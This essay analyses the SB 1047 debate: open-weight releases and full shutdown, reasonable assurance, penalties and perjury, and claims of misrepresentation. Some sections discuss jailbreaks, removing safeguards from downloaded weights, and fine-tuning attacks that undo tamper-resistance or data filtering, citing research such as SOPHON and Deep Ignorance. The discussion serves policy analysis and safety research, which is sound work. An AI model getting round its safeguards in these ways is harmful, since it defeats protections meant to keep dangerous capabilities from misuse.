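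Foster raised a problem that a limit on computing could not solve. Developer A releases a safe model, developer B releases a dangerous one, and developer C cheaply combines the two. The bill treated a combination of a model with other software as a derivative, so A might be held responsible for a combination that was dangerous only because of B's model. Mowshowitz thought his new baseline would solve this, since A's model would add nothing that a safe model could not.

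The June 5 text did not clearly produce that result. Combinations still counted as derivatives, and C could make one without any fine-tuning. The harm would also be much harder to cause without B's model, and nothing in the definition separated A's contribution from B's. The August text dealt with the case by excluding harm from combined software if the covered model had not materially contributed to the harm. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 has a similar exclusion.

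A commenter on the May post, evidently Foster, welcomed Mowshowitz's two amendments but objected to fixing the bill one case at a time, because the drafters could not foresee every case and there were probably others like these. The commenter instead proposed a general duty requiring developers to ensure that training or releasing a model did not make hazardous capabilities significantly easier to acquire. Each developer would then have answered for the difference its own model made. The August text moved in this direction by excluding harms that the developer's own actions had not caused or materially enabled.

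### Full shutdown and open releases

Many open-source developers objected to the requirement that a developer be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of its model. They concluded that the bill would make open releases illegal, because nobody can switch off copies that strangers have downloaded.

Mowshowitz answered that the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, with its copies and derivatives, on all devices "within custody, control, or possession of a person". He took this to mean the developer's own devices and any it rented remotely, so the developer would not have to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. The developer did have to keep the weights secure during training and testing, but Mowshowitz knew of no advanced open developer that did not already do this.

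The June 5 text replaced the vague phrase "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, and excluded models released under standard licenses that the parties had not negotiated individually. The California Chamber of Commerce still found the exclusions hard to interpret, and the Assembly committee simplified the rule to cover only derivatives the developer controlled. These changes support Mowshowitz's view of what the drafters intended, but the critics had a reason to ask for clearer wording.

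Mowshowitz regretted the exception. He thought it favored open models at the expense of safety, because the ability to shut down a dangerous model is most valuable when the model has spread beyond its developer. Under the June amendments, developers also no longer had to file incident reports about copies outside their control.

Mowshowitz acknowledged that, even with the exception, the bill could eventually limit open models more than closed ones. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor its users, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A company that publishes its weights gives up these options, but it would have had to meet the same standard for preventing critical harms before release.

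That was Ball's main concern in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. He conceded that he should have written that the bill could outlaw new open-source *foundation* models, meaning the large models that others build on. But he thought that even if derivatives were exempt, the duties on the original developer could still end open releases of such models. Mowshowitz replied that if anyone could make a highly capable open model dangerous at almost no cost, its developer should not release it. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a developer can publish a model's weights and still prevent other people from making it dangerous.

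### Whether open weights can be made safe

Mowshowitz's standing view, which he used as a section heading in his newsletter, was that "Open Weights Are Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This". In the May 2 post, he told developers to assume that a malicious user would begin by removing a model's safeguards. Neither training a model to refuse dangerous requests nor leaving a compact set of dangerous data out of its training would help, he wrote.

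A week later he found a possible exception. In *AI #63*, his roundup of May 9, he discussed a method by Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, that aims to make a model resist being fine-tuned for chosen tasks. The method alternates between two kinds of training. In one, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a forbidden task, then adjusts the original weights so that this fine-tuning works badly. In the other, the developer trains the model on its normal task so that it stays useful. The combined objective is to minimize

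−(error on the forbidden task after simulated fine-tuning) + μ × (error on the normal task)

where μ sets how much weight the normal task receives. In tests on image classifiers and image generators, fine-tuning a protected model for a forbidden task cost about as much as training a new model from scratch, or more.

Mowshowitz called the approach really cool but doubted that it would be enough, because the researchers had used tiny models and attackers might find other ways to modify the weights. Jack Clark of Anthropic noted that a developer can only block misuse it has thought of. Mowshowitz added that blocking the known dangers could make safety tests less informative. Testers usually check the easiest dangerous abilities first, and a model that lacks those probably lacks the harder ones too. But if the developer has specifically blocked the easy ones, testers learn little about the rest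 when the model passes. He also expected a sufficiently intelligent model to work out the missing knowledge for itself.

Later research gave stronger evidence for leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which is close to what Moran had described. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed documents about biology that could have dangerous uses. They found suspect documents with a keyword search, and in some versions they then used a small classifier to choose which to remove. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

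The filtered models did poorly on a test of potentially dangerous biology knowledge but showed no loss of other abilities. The filtering remained effective even after the researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed, over as many as 10,000 steps. Attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Mowshowitz had therefore been too quick to dismiss withholding data.

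The result still falls far short of what the bill would have required. For a model like these, the 25 percent rule would have made the original developer responsible for further training on up to about 137 billion tokens, roughly 460 times as much as O'Brien and colleagues tested. The models were also small, trained with about one four-thousandth of the computing power set as the bill's threshold. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. Another safeguard helped against this, but none of the defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

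Filtering has had a smaller effect on hacking ability in a much larger model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of an open model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but the released model still solved far more of the tasks than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3 percent.

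This fits Mowshowitz's expectation that general ability would make up for missing knowledge. Finding and exploiting software flaws relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which a developer cannot remove without making the model much less useful. The 81 percent score is also for the model as Moonshot released it, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing skills back in.

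## Safety assurances, penalties and the charge of misrepresentation

Critics often described the bill's safety standards as stricter than they were. Dean Ball (2024), in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, wrote that developers would have to "guarantee" that their models had no hazardous capability, which he thought very hard to do for a general-purpose tool. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had needed to promise, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. The bill did not require a guarantee, but the exemption's test, whether a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, came fairly close to one. On June 5 Senator Wiener replaced it with reasonable assurance, the standard that safety protocols already had to meet. He also added a definition stating that the term "does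 not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

### Assurance while jailbreaks remained unsolved

Jessica Taylor doubted that any developer could honestly give even reasonable assurance. Users could get around the safeguards of the leading models with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model break its rules, and nobody knew how to prevent this. A developer that vouched for its protocol would therefore be claiming something it had no good reason to believe.

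Mowshowitz agreed that jailbreaks were unsolved, so he concluded that developers should assume users would jailbreak their models and should test them in that state. Experts in fields such as biology would test a version without effective safeguards. If it could not help them cause a catastrophe, the ordinary version could not either. The bill supported this approach, since it counted hazardous capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified a model. Mowshowitz thought he could already give reasonable assurance for every public model, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini.

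This method works only while models lack the dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz expected that to change at some point, and said developers would then have to limit access to a model or not release it. The change came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said that, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological weapons when it released ChatGPT agent that July.

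Neither company held its model back. Anthropic tightened security around the weights and added classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and block help with such weapons. In May 2024, Mowshowitz had described a defense like this that would catch enough jailbreaks to leave a criminal no better off, but he wrote that nobody yet had a method for it. A developer in Anthropic's position could not have claimed the exemption, but it could have argued that its safeguards gave reasonable assurance. For companies that run their own models, Taylor's objection is therefore weaker than it was. It still applies to open releases, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the classifiers.

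In August 2024, Wiener replaced reasonable assurance with a duty to take "reasonable care". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a review of opponents' claims, says the change would make safety work less rigorous. It would also bring more legal certainty, because courts have applied that standard for hundreds of years. The review adds that false claims about developers having to prove safety probably contributed to the change. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the new standard somewhat weak and feared that very rich companies would "make mincemeat" of it. SB 53 is weaker still on this point because, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it sets no particular standard for what a developer's safety plan must achieve.

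### When the duties began

In February, Mowshowitz had denied that the bill imposed a precautionary rule before training. Ball's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* quoted the duties that a developer without an exemption had to meet "before initiating training", and called Mowshowitz "unambiguously wrong".

Ball was right about the timing. Mowshowitz had summarized the same duties earlier in his post, so he may have meant only that developers did not have to prove a model safe before training it, which was true. His May post presented the duties as conditions for training but left out the ban on training when an unreasonable risk remained, the only rule that could have stopped a project before it started.

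### Lawsuits and penalties

Developers needed no advance approval from the state, so enforcement depended on lawsuits by the Attorney General. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), its analysis for the April hearing, put the maximum civil penalty at 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. The June amendments based the percentages on the market price of the computing used in training. If that computing cost $100 million, a developer would have paid at most $10 million for its first violation.

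Jeremy Howard and others said the bill would create unreasonable liability. Mowshowitz replied that its only liability was a penalty tied to training cost, and that a developer who tried in good faith to take reasonable precautions would have a complete defense even after a catastrophe. Both claims went further than the bill. Under the June 5 text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a court could also award damages to injured people, including punitive damages, and order a developer to shut a model down. If someone had suffered harm or the public faced an imminent threat, the court could order the developer to delete the weights. It could hold affiliated companies liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

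The good-faith clause covered only developers that had wrongly claimed an exemption and reported the error in time. A developer that found its mistake later would have had to show that its original decision was reasonable, meaning it had considered the risks and testing problems that comparable developers or standards bodies had already identified. The other duties mostly required reasonable precautions, so a developer could have defended itself well by showing that it had been careful, but not by showing only that it had meant well.

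Mowshowitz also suggested that the bill could reduce developers' liability by acting as a safe harbor. Victims of a catastrophe could already sue, and a company that had followed the state's rules could cite its compliance in its defense. He did not know how well this would work. The bill offered no formal protection, because it added to the duties in other laws and did not limit anyone's existing rights, but a developer could still have used its compliance as evidence that it had been careful.

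In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) thought the bill's liability was too weak. He wanted strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts already apply it to activities such as blasting and crop dusting. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to prove that a developer's precautions fell short, which Weil thought would be extraordinarily difficult if nobody had come up with a better safety plan at the time.

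Weil also objected to basing penalties on training costs, which may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. A harmless model trained with $1 billion of computing would have carried a maximum penalty of $100 million for a first violation, ten times the maximum for a dangerous model trained with $100 million. He preferred penalties based on risk, along with compulsory insurance. He welcomed the punitive damages that legislators had added in committee. A catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer could pay, so the threat of having to compensate victims would not be enough to make developers careful.

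Weil's criticism is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill exposed developers to sweeping liability. Mowshowitz conceded elsewhere in the May post that the state might find it very difficult to win a civil judgment.

### Perjury

Ball pointed out that Mowshowitz's February post did not mention perjury. He wrote that any developer who certified a model as safe and was wrong would risk four years in jail. Brian Chau, executive director of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, said the bill would make a paperwork mistake a felony. His newsletter, From the New World, warned that the state would incarcerate developers who failed to predict how people would use their models.

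Mowshowitz answered in Asterisk that California's perjury law applies only to people who know that their statement is false. This is enough to answer the claim about honest mistakes. Ball himself had asked how an uncertain claim about the future could be knowingly false, but he said he chose to read the bill as written. The bill as written, however, relied on the existing crime of perjury, which requires knowing that the statement is false. According to Brookings, Wiener also told Y Combinator and a16z in the summer that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model were not perjury.

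Mowshowitz also argued that perjury prosecutions are rare. He put federal ones at 300 to 400 a year out of more than 80,000 criminal cases, or at most half of 1 percent. For California in 2022, he cited nine convictions for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined, none of them in the Northern District, which includes San Francisco. But the Northern District is a federal court district, so these numbers appear to leave out the state courts, where California would have prosecuted a false filing under SB 1047. A commenter on the post argued that low numbers are not reassuring, because officials bring such unusual cases when they want to punish someone for another reason.

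*California Senate Passes SB 1047*, which Ball published in Hyperdimensional after the May vote, offered further evidence that the risk of prosecution was serious. The Senate Appropriations Committee had listed higher incarceration costs among the bill's expenses. Ball also wrote that the Frontier Model Division would write the jury instructions for perjury trials, under which jurors would consider how rigorous a developer's safety protocol was.

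The cost estimate was relevant because the bill did extend perjury to new documents, but the estimate did not show that mistakes would count as perjury. Ball was almost certainly wrong about the jury instructions. The Division could only propose them to the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts and could reject them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had described them as instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability.

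Taylor's objection is a better reason to worry about perjury. If nobody could honestly give reasonable assurance, an executive who certified compliance might have known that the statement was false. Declining the exemption would not have removed the risk, because the annual certification carried the same penalty. So the danger to honest developers depended on whether reasonable assurance was possible, which it probably was for the models of 2024.

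The August amendments replaced the perjury penalty with California's usual civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. They also prevented the Attorney General from suing over poor safety practices until a critical harm had happened or was imminent, a change Anthropic had asked for. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor each year and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Mowshowitz reported in his August guide that the fines stayed at 10 and 30 percent but applied only after harm.

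Brookings thought that removing the perjury provision might make little difference, since convictions were so rare, but that delaying lawsuits made the bill much less protective. Marcus complained that the state could no longer act against obvious negligence before it led to a disaster.

### How literally to read the law

Ball thought the only practical way to analyze a bill was to assume that the state could enforce it more or less to the letter, especially on a subject with so little case law. He wrote in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that anyone who had tried to build a nuclear power plant knew how strictly officials could apply the law, and that federal agencies had spent two decades stretching existing laws to gain power. He expected AI to become more political, so he wanted to know who would exercise any discretion in enforcement. Courts might correct a bad interpretation, he argued,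 but the lawsuit could bankrupt a young company first.

In February, Mowshowitz had repeated a joke by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about what would happen if the state enforced every law as written, and added that everyone would be in jail within a week. Ball replied that this was a criticism of American law and a poor reason to add more laws.

Neither Ball nor Mowshowitz read the bill in one consistent way. Ball ignored its broad definition of artificial intelligence because he expected courts to narrow it. Mowshowitz relied on the exact wording when it helped him, as on perjury and shutdowns. When a reader of his August guide suggested that California's Supreme Court would interpret the law however was politically convenient, Mowshowitz answered that the court would rule that "the law says what it says", and that he would happily bet on it.

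The June text required courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. This supports Mowshowitz's view that judges would have avoided absurd results. It also gives some support to Ball's fears, because a court could have used the same requirement to interpret vague phrases such as "comparable severity" broadly.

Ball proposed relying on laws against conduct such as murder, theft and fraud, whatever technology the criminal used, and updating them where AI made new crimes possible. Mowshowitz, in his mid-May roundup *AI #64*, thought this was fine for current models and much better than the European Union's rules for particular uses of AI. But he did not think punishing people afterward would do much to prevent a catastrophe. The August version of the bill moved some way toward Ball's approach by limiting lawsuits to cases of actual or imminent harm.

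### The accusation of lying

Mowshowitz accused some opponents of misstating the bill, and his clearest example was Alliance for the Future. The group claimed that the bill would concentrate "even military power" in the Frontier Model Division, and that the Division would have "police powers" and could jail developers "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". These claims were false because the Division could not arrest anyone, bring a lawsuit or block a release. The nearest thing to military power in the bill was the Division's duty to issue guidance on which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. The bill did not change the governor's powers.

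Mowshowitz understated the Division's powers. He argued that it was not a new regulatory agency because it would belong to the Department of Technology. His short list of its tasks, which ended with "That's all", left out charging fees and advising the Attorney General on violations. It mentioned guidance, but not that developers had to follow it. Chau's description of the Division as "a new regulatory entity" was therefore fair. Chau's complaint that officials could change the standards was also reasonable, though he exaggerated when he said they could do so "at will". His claim that they could "direct criminal liability" had no basis in the bill.

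*AI #64* went further in a segment titled "Lying about SB 1047", which first criticized a thread by Jess Myers, another critic of the bill. The thread appeared days after Mowshowitz's 13,000-word rebuttal. He said it read as if someone had searched his long post for people with misconceptions, copied their claims without checking them and presented those people as authorities. Myers called SB 1047 the worst bill she had seen. Mowshowitz said this was obviously false, because a proposal from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was far worse by her own standards. He said that anyone who recognizes a fraud and keeps presenting the source as credible is also a fraud.

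He did not accuse everyone in the thread. He believed Quintin Pope was trying to understand the bill, and he accepted that several others might have been doing the same or simply giving valid opinions.

The segment does not prove that Myers lied. Mowshowitz did not go through the thread's claims one by one or show that she knew any of them were false, the same knowledge he said a perjury conviction would require. Her remark about the worst bill was an opinion, and she may not have seen the other proposal. He had a stronger case that she was careless, if she repeated claims he had already answered in detail.

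The segment also criticized Martin Casado of a16z, who had posted a screenshot of signatories to a warning about human extinction from AI. He called them the group behind SB 1047 and dismissed the danger as science fiction. When someone sarcastically pointed out how prominent the signatories were, he replied that they were "bootleggers and baptists", a term for an alliance between people who profit from a rule and people who sincerely believe in it.

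Casado had also written in the Wall Street Journal that "little tech" deserved a voice in AI policy. Mowshowitz said the article portrayed concern about AI safety as a plot by large companies to kill open source. Its main evidence, he wrote, was that these companies had agreed to join a government board on protecting critical infrastructure. Joining such a board is weak evidence of a plot. But Casado's claims were mostly about people's motives and the likelihood of extinction, so they could not be checked against the bill's text. Mowshowitz said he would stop responding to Casado in most cases.

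In the same roundup, Mowshowitz treated Will Rinehart's article in The Dispatch as a serious analysis but thought it overlooked how easily smaller developers could get exemptions. Rinehart also argued that the First Amendment might protect AI models, because courts have treated computer code as speech. Mowshowitz replied that those rulings protected people who published code to express ideas, and that a model's weights are just an array of numbers. He expected the law to survive a challenge but admitted a court might disagree. No court had to decide the question because Newsom vetoed the bill.

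Chau felt vindicated by the August amendments. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* said the state would no longer arrest researchers for publishing open models. The earlier bill had not allowed such arrests, even though it included the perjury penalty that Wiener removed. The article also said Wiener had eliminated the Frontier Model Division "in name only" by creating a Board of Frontier Models. This was partly right, because the board could still issue guidance and change the thresholds for covered models. But its role was narrower, and developers would have sent their compliance statements to the Attorney General.

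Brookings agreed with Mowshowitz that opponents had misrepresented the standard of proof and the risk of perjury. It was less sure about their complaints over the shutdown rule, which it said had been ambiguous until August. Ball kept his objections, but wrote in *SB 1047 is Amended* that "bickering, my own included" over matters such as jury instructions had distracted from his main concern. He believed a similar law in the early years of computing would have left the industry worse off.
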